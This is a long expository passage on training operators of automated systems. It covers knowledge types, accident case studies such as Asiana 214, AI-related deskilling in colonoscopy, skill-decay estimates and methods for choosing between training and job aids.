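Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, found much less benefit from theory. Their participants ran a simulated factory called PLANT (Production Levels and Network Troubleshooting). Morris, Rouse and Fath (1985), in *PLANT*, present it as a tool for studying how people solve problems in process control. In the simulation, fluid flows through a series of tanks connected by valves (Jelsma and Bijlstra, 1990, *Process*). The operator tries to make as much of an unspecified product as possible while dealing with failures such as faulty valves.

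All four groups received minimal instructions on running the plant, and one group received nothing more. A second group also received procedures, meaning guidelines for operating the plant, and a third also received principles, meaning the relationships that governed how the plant changed over time. The fourth received both, and also learned how the two fitted together, according to the dissertation behind the study, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (Morris, 1983).

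A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but this made no difference to how much they produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar faults. The two groups with procedures did keep the plant steadier, while the principles had no apparent effect on performance. Steadiness matters because swinging output was one of the marks of an inexperienced operator in the studies Bainbridge cited.

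Both studies can be right, because their participants learned different kinds of facts. The phaser diagram showed what each control did, and a user could read the next step from it. An operator who learns a principle about how a plant behaves over time may understand why a tank is filling but still not know which valve to turn, or how far. Such a principle resembles the invented physics in Kieras's third experiment, which people also learned but could not use.

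The tasks differed as well. The phaser panel had a few switch positions and did not change while the user thought. PLANT kept running, and its operators had to maintain production while they looked for the fault, which may have left them little time to reason from principles. Morris recommended helping operators use the knowledge they already have, which fits the finding that people could answer questions about the plant but ran it no better. Because the studies differed in several ways at once, they cannot show which difference mattered most. Principles may also have had an effect that the PLANT study did not detect.

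The most worrying result for an employer is that neither procedures nor principles helped with unfamiliar faults, which are a major reason for keeping an operator. Two theses from Loughborough University suggest that procedures alone prepare people poorly for such faults. Kontogiannis (1989) found that people who had learned procedures got worse when they moved to a new task and did less well than people who had learned a model of the plant. The model group had kept applying the theory by experimenting with the process.

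Rasheed (1996) compared two groups of 20 people on a simple simulated plant. The group taught the plant's basic principles remembered more and transferred their learning better when they could construct their own responses. In the group given written procedures, some people were much less willing than others to abandon them. A course for operators therefore needs to include faults that the written procedures do not cover, so that trainees practise deciding when to stop following the procedures.

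### Choosing a method for each kind of knowledge

Rouse also matched teaching methods to the two kinds of knowledge. He judged each method by its effectiveness (how well people learn and retain what it teaches) and its efficiency (the time and resources it needs).

| Method | System knowledge | Operational knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: lectures, films, demonstrations | Effective and efficient | Not effective |
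| Active: mock-ups and simulators | Effective but inefficient | Effective, at varying cost |
| Real experience: apprenticeship, practice on the equipment | Very inefficient | Effective but slow |

The phaser experiments are consistent with the top left cell of the table. A short text, a diagram and a quiz gave most people a usable understanding of the device in under 20 minutes. The quiz was important because it let the experimenters be sure that everyone in the model group had learned the material. Most quiz errors concerned the selector knob and the meaning of the indicator lights, which were facts people would need for diagnosis.

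Rouse points out that slow learning on the job costs less than it seems, because trainees do useful work while they learn. This is true of routine work, but serious faults are too rare to learn from on the job. The employer has to create them, either in a simulator or by causing malfunctions in real equipment. Trainees produce nothing useful during this practice, so its full cost falls on the training budget.

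Trainers can also save time by teaching procedures in a sensible order. In a later experiment with the same panel, Kieras broke each procedure down into small rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". The number of rules that were new to the learner accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in training time. Learners barely looked at instructions for steps they already knew. However, a particularly complex procedure took longer to learn than the number of new rules predicted if it was taught first. A sensible order therefore starts with a simple procedure and adds a few new steps at a time.

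Morris recommended that both training and assessment include spoken or written content and experience with the real or simulated process. PLANT shows why a written test cannot replace the practical part, since an employer using one to choose operators would have learned which candidates had studied the principles but not which could run the plant.

### When the training does not match the automation

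Real equipment is much harder to explain than the phaser panel because designers keep adding functions. In *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction*, Strauch (2017), a retired US accident investigator, reviewed accident reports and research on expertise to find out why operators of automated systems keep making the same mistakes. Strauch argues that the causes lie in how automation, expertise and training combine. The automation offers more functions than operators need, and its displays may hide what it is doing. Training programmes lack the time and money to cover it all, so operators have to pick up the missing expertise during real work, and many never do.

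Strauch's tribute to Bainbridge describes three airliner accidents in which the crew relied on the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, to manage the plane's speed and did not notice that the speed was wrong. The autothrottle malfunctioned in New York in 1984 and Amsterdam in 2009. In San Francisco in 2013, it worked as designed, but the pilots did not know how it was supposed to behave.

The third accident was Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul on 6 July 2013. Both pilots at the controls were captains. One was flying the approach as part of his initial experience on this type of aircraft, and the other was his instructor, as an account by the Flight Safety Foundation explains. During the final approach, the trainee captain selected a mode called flight level change. The slides in NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation by the US National Transportation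 Safety Board, set out what followed:

1. The trainee did not announce the change of mode. The instructor was setting the flaps at about the same moment and probably did not notice it.
2. The automatic flight system began a climb, although the aircraft needed to descend.
3. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. The autothrottle went into a mode called hold, in which it no longer controlled the speed.

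The pilots still expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed. A small indication on the display showed the mode, but no sound drew their attention to it. The aircraft was flying about 20 knots below the 132 knots they had selected, and they recognised the problem only seconds before it struck the edge of the runway, killing three people.

*Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* attributes the trainee's action to a "faulty mental model" of the automation. He misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle controlled speed together in this mode, what happened if a pilot overrode the thrust levers, and when the autothrottle would switch itself back on. Investigators thought simpler design and better training could each make such errors less likely.

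These facts meet both of Kieras's conditions. A pilot who knows that the autothrottle stops controlling the speed in hold mode can infer that someone has to move the levers by hand. Further lessons on how a wing produces lift would not have revealed this. But operational habits could also have saved the aircraft. The NTSB's probable cause included inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the landing. A pilot can check the speed and abandon a landing without understanding the autothrottle.

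Accounts differ on what the airline could have taught. Strauch writes that Boeing had not told its customers about this feature, and that neither the pilots nor the airline's instructors knew of it. The NTSB found, more mildly, that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training "inadequately described" the systems. The contributing factors reported by the Flight Safety Foundation also include poor training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. According to Strauch, the airline told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged manual flying.

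Strauch finds the same pattern at sea. The captain of a cruise ship and his deputy entered the wrong sea state into its automatic navigation system, which then steered erratically. They raised the limit on its turns to silence the alarms, and left the bridge to the second mate, who knew nothing about the settings. When the turns became severe, he switched to manual steering, which was the standard response, but he could not tell what he was correcting and made the ship swing harder. It leaned 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured.

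Accident reports leave out the many half-trained operators who never had an accident, so they cannot show how much a better course would reduce the risk. But there is other evidence that the gap in training is common. Strauch cites a 2013 report in which the US Federal Aviation Administration observed that pilots often "train themselves during unsupervised line operations", meaning on ordinary flights. He also doubts that more training is always the answer, since a system can have more functions than any affordable course could cover. Removing functions that nobody needs would reduce the amount operators have to be taught.

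### What "how it works" means for a learned model

Engineers had written the rules of the Boeing's autothrottle, so in principle the pilots could have been taught those rules. This is much harder with a learned model, such as the neural network inside an AI assistant or a system that reads medical scans. Its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, and its developers cannot give the user a diagram of what each part will do.

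Under Kieras's conditions, most general facts about how neural networks work, such as those about layers, weights and training data, are not worth teaching to users, just as the energon rings were not. A few general facts do meet the conditions. For example, a language model can write a convincing reference to a document that does not exist. A lawyer who knows this can infer that every reference needs looking up.

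The most useful knowledge about an AI system is often what the model is connected to, such as its data and tools, which the user can understand even when how the model works internally is obscure. Suppose an AI system reads each chest scan without access to the patient's earlier scans. A radiologist who knows this can infer that the system cannot detect whether a spot has grown, and will compare the scans personally. A programmer should know which files an AI assistant can read and whether it has run the code it wrote.

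Users also need to know what the system's signals mean. A light on the phaser panel proved that a component was working and had power, but Xu and colleagues found that an AI system's confidence score does not prove that its answer is correct. Users who check only the low-confidence answers may therefore miss errors they could have corrected.

Users who cannot infer a model's errors from its internals can still learn where it tends to make them. *What Do We Tell Drivers* (Casner, 2019) describes a simple version of this, in which carmakers add pages to the manuals of cars with driving automation. These pages explain which buttons to press and list in detail the situations in which the system may not work as expected. Casner considers them necessary first steps, but reading the list gives drivers no practice at recognising those situations at speed.

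Checking can be far more productive when the operator knows where errors are likely. Suppose an AI system extracts figures from 1,000 forms, of which 100 are handwritten. It gets 30 of the handwritten forms wrong but only 18 of the other 900. A clerk who has time to check 100 forms and picks them at random will come across about five errors on average. If the clerk knows that the system does worse on handwriting and checks the 100 handwritten forms instead, that number rises to 30.

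An employer could teach this during onboarding, the introduction that new users get before they start work with a system:

1. Collect cases from the employer's own work in which someone has established the right answer, and run the system on them.
2. Group the errors by features that a user can see before reading the system's answer, such as handwriting or a poor-quality scan.
3. Show trainees a mixture of cases and ask them to predict whether the system will be right, then reveal the result.
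4. Test them on new cases, counting both the errors they catch and the correct answers they wrongly reject.

The exercise should include plenty of cases that the system gets right. Otherwise trainees may learn to distrust it everywhere, and the harm from their mistaken overrides could outweigh the benefit of the errors they catch. Comparing trainees with a group given only a general description of the system would show whether the exercise was worthwhile. If nobody can describe the errors by features that users can see, users have little to learn, and the employer needs another way to catch the errors.

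None of the phaser or PLANT experiments involved a learned model, so applying their findings to AI systems is an inference. The connections in the phaser panel also stayed the same from week to week, whereas an update can change where an AI system goes wrong without changing anything on the screen. The employer should therefore rerun its collected cases after each update and tell users what has changed.

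### A syllabus for one task

The night operator at the invented water-treatment works must be able to detect a low chlorine dose even when a drifting sensor hides it. If the sensor starts to read too high, the controller reduces the dose until the screen shows the target level again. Suppose the works has also bought an AI system that recommends a new target when the river water quality changes.

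| Item | Kind | What it allows the operator to do | How to teach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the water, the chlorine and the sensor's signal | System | Infer that a faulty sensor can lower the dose while the screen looks normal | Diagram and quiz |
| What each light and reading proves | System | Avoid taking "pump running" to mean that chlorine is flowing | Diagram and quiz |
| Organic matter in the water uses up chlorine | System | Expect a low reading after heavy rain, even if all the equipment works | Short talk with past records |
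| Testing a water sample by hand | Operational | Get a reading that does not depend on the sensor | Practice at the works |
| What to do if the sample and the screen disagree | Operational | Repeat the test, then act on the sample | Practice with prepared samples |
| Controlling the dose by hand, including how long to wait between changes | Operational | Restore the dose without making it swing | Simulator, then supervised work |
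| Stopping the supply and calling for help | Operational | Protect the town if the dose cannot be restored | Drill |
| Finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault | Both | Decide which part to stop trusting | Simulator, with unannounced faults |
| What information the AI system receives | System | Recognise a change in the river that it cannot detect | Diagram and quiz |
| Conditions in which its recommendations have been wrong | System | Know when to check them most carefully | Predicting its errors on past cases |
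| Rejecting a recommendation and setting the target by hand | Operational | Keep control of the dose | Practice on the simulator |

The delay between changing the dose and seeing the effect is a fact about the system, but the table gives it as an instruction to wait for a set time. Results from PLANT suggest that people may learn such a relationship and still fail to use it, whereas operating guidelines made users steadier. The trainer can explain the reason for the wait in a sentence.

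The syllabus leaves out the electrochemistry of the sensor and the mathematics of the controller because, although both are relevant to the plant, neither would change what the operator does. The technician who repairs the sensor needs to learn different topics. The syllabus includes the effect of organic matter because it is another possible cause of a low reading, and the right response to it is to raise the dose and leave the equipment alone.

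The trainer would start with the diagram, as Kieras and Bovair did, and then teach the hand test, because several later procedures begin with that test. The trainer would introduce unfamiliar faults after the operator can control the dose reliably.

An assessor can test both kinds of knowledge with one simulator exercise. The screen shows chlorine at its target of 0.5 milligrams per litre, but the operator's sample shows 0.4. The operator should repeat the test, conclude that the sensor is reading high, and take the dose out of automatic control before raising it. An operator who knows only the procedure for a low dose might raise the target on the screen, leaving the dose controlled by the faulty sensor's readings. In another version, both the screen and the sample show 0.4. The sensor is then probably working, and the operator has to check the pump, the chlorine supply and the condition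 of the water.

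## How fast skills fade when automation does the work

An operator at the invented water-treatment works may pass the test with the faulty chlorine sensor and then not meet one on shift for years, by which time the skill may have faded. Laboratory researchers measure how fast skills fade by training people, leaving them without practice for weeks or months, and testing them again. Field researchers study how well pilots or doctors work unaided after automation has arrived. Laboratory studies give clearer numbers, but field studies are closer to most operators' situation because operators usually keep doing part of the job.

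### Why some skills fade faster than others

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, note that time itself may not be what makes a skill fade. During a long gap, operators also don't use their working knowledge or get feedback on it, and Bainbridge thought such knowledge depends on both. People remember best in conditions like those they learned in, so an operator trained in a quiet classroom may recall less in a noisy control room.

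According to earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues drew on, the best protection against skill fade is overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after getting it right. In one experiment they cite, people learned to take apart and reassemble an M60 machine gun, and those who overlearned more lost less of the skill.

Hand control gets a lot of this protection. Keeping a tank at its level or an aircraft on its approach path is a continuous task that needs a small correction every few seconds, so someone who does it for an hour practises much the same correction hundreds of times.

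A procedure, such as a pre-flight check, consists of separate steps in a fixed order. Procedures get less practice than continuous skills because each step comes up only once per run. Earlier experiments found fairly consistently that people retain continuous skills better than procedures, even over months or years. The tests may explain part of the difference, since a forgotten step counts as an error but a slightly unsteady movement may not.

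Diagnosing faults depends on recalling facts and reasoning from them, and automation gives operators few occasions to do either. They can still practise both in their heads, and mental practice helps more with mental tasks than with physical ones. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed mentally, because they counted that as practice. Their finding that mental skills fade faster than physical ones therefore applies to people who do not rehearse the task between tests. Operators who regularly talk through possible faults may lose less of their diagnostic skill.

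Scanning, the habit of looking over instruments or a scene systematically, is harder to classify because it is partly skill and partly attention. An operator who has come to rely on alarms may still know how to scan but no longer bother, and may well scan properly when an assessor is watching.

### Laboratory estimates of the loss

Arthur and colleagues combined 189 results from 53 articles. They measured skill loss as *d*, the change in average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The loss was negligible immediately after training (*d* = −0.01), but *d* reached −1.4 after more than a year without using the skill. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then performs worse than about 92 per cent of newly trained people.

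People lost less skill on physical tasks than on mental ones, and less on natural tasks, such as typing or instrument flying, than on artificial ones, such as mazes. Their accuracy also declined more than their speed, so an operator who takes over after a long gap may act almost as fast as before but make more mistakes. However, an earlier review of space-flight skills found that speed on motor tasks declined first.

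People also appeared to lose less when they only had to recognise the right answer than when they had to recall it. A multiple-choice refresher test can therefore overstate how ready an operator is for a control room, where they have to recall what to do.

Laboratory studies supplied 88 per cent of the results. Since people retained skill at natural tasks better than at artificial ones, the averages may overstate skill loss in real jobs.

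Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, used much more evidence, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, but only on procedural skills with a physical component. They estimated that without practice, performance fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 on measures of speed or of speed and accuracy combined. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined measures.

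Tatel and Ackerman also want researchers to separate what people have retained from what they relearn during the test. An operator who fumbles the first attempt and does well on the next four has a good average, but a real takeover may allow only one attempt.

*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, likewise links greater decay to longer disuse, heavier mental demands and fixed sequences.

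### Airline pilots

According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual control largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation, their diagnosis of failures and their decisions about what to do next. The pilots' minds also wandered more.

This fits the laboratory finding that physical skills last better, but manual skill may also have lasted partly because pilots kept using it on ordinary flights. Airline pilots normally take off by hand and often land by hand, but they seldom have to work out where the aircraft is without a map display.

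Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, three doctors who have studied skill loss from automation in medicine, cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the needles* (2016) as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. A pilot may still be able to land by hand but hold a less exact course than before, and an airline that records only whether pilots complete the approach would miss that change.

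### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The three doctors' own research has become the main evidence on AI and deskilling. It concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

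*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience.

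| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Patients' median age | 62 | 59 |
| Male patients | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| Patients given sedation | 77.1% | 81.9% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

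Disuse alone probably does not explain such a large fall. Only about three months had passed, and the doctors still did 47 per cent of the later colonoscopies without AI. Tatel and Ackerman estimate that even people who stop practising completely lose only about a quarter of a standard deviation of accuracy in three months.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking growths. Doctors who kept searching this narrowly without AI would find fewer adenomas, even if they still knew how to search properly.

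### How well the Polish result stands up

The study included few doctors, and their detection rates changed by different amounts. The five women's combined rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's combined rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be due to chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the best centres may have had large falls because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This would explain the overall fall only if the earlier period had been unusually good across the four centres as a whole.

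The patients also differed in sex and age. The larger share of men should have raised the detection rate, because men have more adenomas than women, while the slightly lower age should have reduced it. Adjusting for both barely changed the result. But the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not rule out other differences.

Workload is a more serious problem. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take other patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that doctors could have found fewer adenomas because they were tired or hurried. Withdrawal times, which show how long a doctor spends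 inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, could have helped to test this, but the researchers had no record of them.

The results with AI switched on add to the doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4 per cent unaided before AI was introduced, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet in 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Something such as the workload or the mix of patients may therefore have lowered detection both with and without AI, or the doctors may have searched less carefully whether or not the AI was on.

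Critics also note that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker for the total number of adenomas. The average per colonoscopy fell by 20 per cent, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but it varies so much between patients that a study of this size could easily miss a real change. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, because doctors found as many as before. If the doctors did get worse, they probably missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

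van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer another reading, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may spend less effort on watching for them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That would be harmless until the AI was off or wrong. The study did not measure these other parts of the work, so it can neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as designed to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

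### What later colonoscopy studies found

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

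| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Adjusting for differences among the doctors and among the patients almost eliminated the less experienced doctors' apparent gain. These doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

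The trial does not rule out deskilling among the experienced doctors. The confidence interval for their change in odds runs from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, almost as large a fall as the one in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, any deskilling might disappear once doctors stop using AI. Relearning could also explain the Norwegian result. The experienced doctors each did between 47 and 260 colonoscopies in the last phase, so a brief loss of skill at the start would hardly affect the average.

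A Japanese study makes it less likely that alternating between working with and without AI is enough to cause a decline in skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 patients at a single centre over three years. Half the rooms had AI, and the same doctors worked with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them.

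But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) also acknowledges that unmeasured differences between patients probably affected some of the results, and that mixed exposure makes it hard to separate the direct effect of AI from what doctors learned by using it.

The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), calls the Polish finding an early signal that does not show a lasting loss of skill or a loss in other specialties. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on unaided performance, although the Norwegian and Japanese studies had already appeared. Including those studies makes the case for deskilling in colonoscopy look weaker than it did in 2025.

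### Lost, missing and mistaken skills

Deskilling is only one reason an operator may be unable to work without automation. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from never-skilling and from mis-skilling, which means acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning, for example by learning the machine's errors.

*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a large study of colonoscopy in US veterans' hospitals, where AI improved the detection of adenomas but not of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. A trainee who learned what to look for from the AI's markings might therefore learn to overlook these lesions, though the study did not test this.

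The Polish study cannot show never-skilling because all its doctors had learned their work without AI. Evidence on learners is mixed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites research in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library became worse at reading and debugging code unaided. But *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results in later colonoscopies among doctors who had trained with AI.

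An employer needs a different test for each problem. To detect deskilling, it has to compare operators with their own earlier performance. To detect never-skilling, it has to compare them with an outside standard, such as the level earlier trainees reached, because they have no better past performance of their own. To detect mis-skilling, it should check whether operators' errors match the machine's. An operator who misses 10 per cent of faults at random will still catch most of the faults the machine misses, but one who misses the same 10 per cent as the machine will catch none of them.

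### Separating lost skill from other causes

A fall in unaided performance can come from lost skill, less effort, different cases or a heavier workload. Each would leave different traces.

| Cause | Test on recorded cases with known answers | Comparison sites without the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Scores fall and recover only with practice | No similar fall |
| Less effort or attention | Scores recover as soon as people know the test counts | No similar fall |
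| Different cases | Scores stay the same | A similar fall if their cases changed too |
| Heavier workload | Scores stay the same if people are rested and have enough time | A similar fall if their workload rose too |

A good study would therefore combine several elements:

1. Choose at random which sites get the automation first, and measure unaided performance at all of them over the same months.
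2. Before the automation arrives and again afterwards, give everyone equally difficult sets of recorded cases.
3. Run the later test twice, once slipped into ordinary work and once as an announced assessment. A poor score only in ordinary work suggests lower effort.
4. Record the first unaided attempts separately from later ones, to see how quickly people recover.
5. Log the time spent on each case and, where possible, eye movements.

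In the veterans' hospital study, the adenoma detection rate at 97 hospitals without the AI devices slipped from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent over the same period, so detection can drift without a new system. Because there were no such comparison sites in Poland, nobody can tell how much of the fall there would have happened anyway.

Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each person works both with and without AI. This design deals well with differences between people, but any skill lost in the first period would carry over into the second. Researchers would have to randomise the order and perhaps allow time for skills to recover between periods.

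Such a study also needs to be large. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers need about 1,250 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of picking up a fall in the detection rate from 30 to 25 per cent. They need more if results vary greatly between doctors. A small employer will need simulated cases to reach such numbers.

### Numbers a planner can use

The monthly rates from Tatel and Ackerman are the best starting point for a skill people have stopped using altogether. They are easier to apply when converted to pass rates. If newly trained operators score one standard deviation above the pass mark on average, and their scores follow a bell curve, about 84 per cent would pass at the end of training. The table shows how many would still pass on their first attempt after a period without practice, assuming everyone loses skill at the same steady rate.

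| Time without practice | Pass rate, judged on accuracy | Pass rate, judged on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 79% |
| 6 months | 70% | 74% |
| 12 months | 52% | 61% |

Based on Arthur and colleagues' figure for more than a year of disuse, the pass rate would be only 34 per cent. From the available research, a planner can estimate only that roughly a third to three-fifths of staff would pass after a year.

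Operators trained to a higher standard can lose some skill and still pass. If the average operator finished training two standard deviations above the pass mark and then lost accuracy at the same rate, about 85 per cent of operators would still pass after a year.

These figures probably overstate how fast skills fade for experienced operators, who have overlearned much of their job, and for any skill that people still use occasionally. They may understate how fast diagnosis fades, because Tatel and Ackerman studied skills with a physical component, and mental skills tend to fade faster. Until an employer has its own results, it could reasonably test diagnosis and rarely used procedures sooner than hand control.

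The fall of 6 percentage points in Poland is not a reliable rate of skill loss to use in planning. It came from one group of doctors over a few unusual months, and its cause is uncertain. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from a slight decline to a loss of more than a third of the original detection rate.

An employer can get better numbers by testing its own operators, preferably before it switches on the automation. After they have spent a year monitoring it, the employer can no longer measure how well they did the job before.

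## Choosing between training and aiding, task by task

An employer that knows what a task demands and roughly how fast people lose the skill still has to choose whether to train them, give them an aid or do both. Around 1990 the US Air Force sponsored a method for making this choice, through a programme called Job Aiding/Training Allocation Technologies. At the time it had increasingly complex equipment, fewer people to run it, recruits with weaker skills and pressure to spend less on training. *Development of a Conceptual Methodology for a Computer-Based Aiding/Training Decision Support System* (Zenyuh, Rouse and colleagues, 1991) describes the method, in which an analyst breaks a job into tasks and compares the options for each.

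### What favours an aid and what favours training

Aids shorten the training people need before they can start work. Foley (1978), in *Executive Summary Concerning the Impact of Advanced Maintenance Data*, explained that they do this by moving information from the "head" to the "book". Aids that spelled out every step of a repair moved the most information.

Shorter training saves a lot of money when people leave soon afterward. Foley put the cost of a US recruit on a first enlistment at $15,000 a year, or $60,000 over four years. Because of long courses and early discharges, some recruits did as little as one year of useful work, so that year cost the services $60,000. If a good aid shortened the course enough to add a second useful year, the cost per useful year would halve.

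In an Air Force experiment reported in *Training Research Abstracts* (1970), high school students with 12 hours of training and a new aid could find certain electronic faults and replace components as well as experienced technicians who used the standard manuals. The technicians did not have the new aid, so the experiment does not show that their experience was worthless. It also does not show how the students would have handled a fault the aid did not cover.

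Training has the advantage when people do many related tasks, because general knowledge carries over from one to another. Zenyuh and colleagues suggest that a small team with broad training may cost more at first but less over the life of the equipment than a larger team of specialists. Training also has the advantage when the work keeps changing, because an aid's instructions may be out of date until someone rewrites them.

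Aids have practical weaknesses too. Foley stressed that an aid works only if people use it during the task, which rules out many aids for emergencies that last a few seconds. Good aids also cost more up front than the services were used to spending, and most earlier attempts to introduce them had "watered down" the designs.

In *Improving community health worker use of malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Zambia*, Harvey, Jennings and colleagues (2008) observed 79 volunteers using a finger-prick test for malaria. One group had only the manufacturer's instructions, another had a mostly pictorial aid, and a third had the aid and three hours of training. After adjustment for differences such as education, the first group carried out 57 per cent of the 16 steps correctly, the second 80 per cent and the third 92 per cent.

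The benefit of training varied a great deal between steps. The table gives unadjusted results for the two groups that had the aid.

| Steps | Aid only | Aid and training |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right finger, cleaning it and letting it dry | 57% | 96% |
| Putting the used lancet straight into the sharps bin | 62% | 96% |
| Waiting 15 minutes before reading the result | 90% | 92% |
| Average for the five steps of running the test itself | 89% | 92% |

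The aid was nearly enough for running the test, and training helped mostly with preparation and safe handling. A trainer with only one hour could therefore concentrate on those. The full course cost just under $175 a person, including staff and travel, and added about two correct steps out of 16.

Harvey and colleagues recruited whoever was available instead of assigning people at random, and they had no group with training but no aid, so their study cannot show how the trained volunteers would have managed without the aid. In a follow-up, *Community Health Workers Use Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests (RDTs) Safely and Accurately*, Counihan, Harvey and colleagues (2012) trained 65 volunteers and gave them tests and aids to use in their villages. The volunteers carried out 87.5 per cent of the critical steps correctly after three months and 100 per cent after six and twelve months, although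 a few misread faint or invalid results. They had both the aid and real work to practise on, and they showed no sign of the fading skills that worry employers of people who only monitor.

### Rules, predictive models and simulations

The Air Force's earlier attempts to weigh training against aiding had taken many person-years, and the results often arrived too late to use. In a 1989 report that Zenyuh and colleagues summarise, Rouse and Johnson proposed three ways to calculate the trade-off.

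**Rules** link the features of a task to a recommendation, such as "if the steps are fixed and there is time to read, provide a checklist". Experts write these rules from experience and experiments, and beginners can apply them quickly. But a beginner may not know what standard of performance the expert had in mind. For example, a checklist may be adequate for changing a filter but not for restarting a reactor.

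**Predictive models** estimate how well people will perform with a particular combination of training and aids. The analyst chooses what to measure and what level is acceptable, so both choices can be challenged. A model might predict that operators with a checklist will take six minutes and make an error in one of every 50 attempts. The employer can then decide whether that is good enough for the task.

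**Simulation** is used when no suitable rule or model exists. The analyst builds or adapts a simulation of the person working with the machine, runs it with different training and aids, and measures the results. Zenyuh and colleagues treat it as a special case of predictive modelling because it still produces a prediction, but it takes more work and expertise.

The Navy already had a rule-based method. *Job Performance Aiding Systems Technology Selection Algorithm* (Booher, 1978) set out nine steps for choosing a combination of aids and training. The analyst made a series of decisions about people's aptitude and experience, the complexity of the task and equipment, and how fully the aid should spell out the procedure. The Navy used the algorithm to choose aids for testing and to find gaps in the research. Zenyuh and colleagues list Booher's decision charts among the tools that could help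 a less experienced analyst decide whether a task calls for training, an aid, both, or either one.

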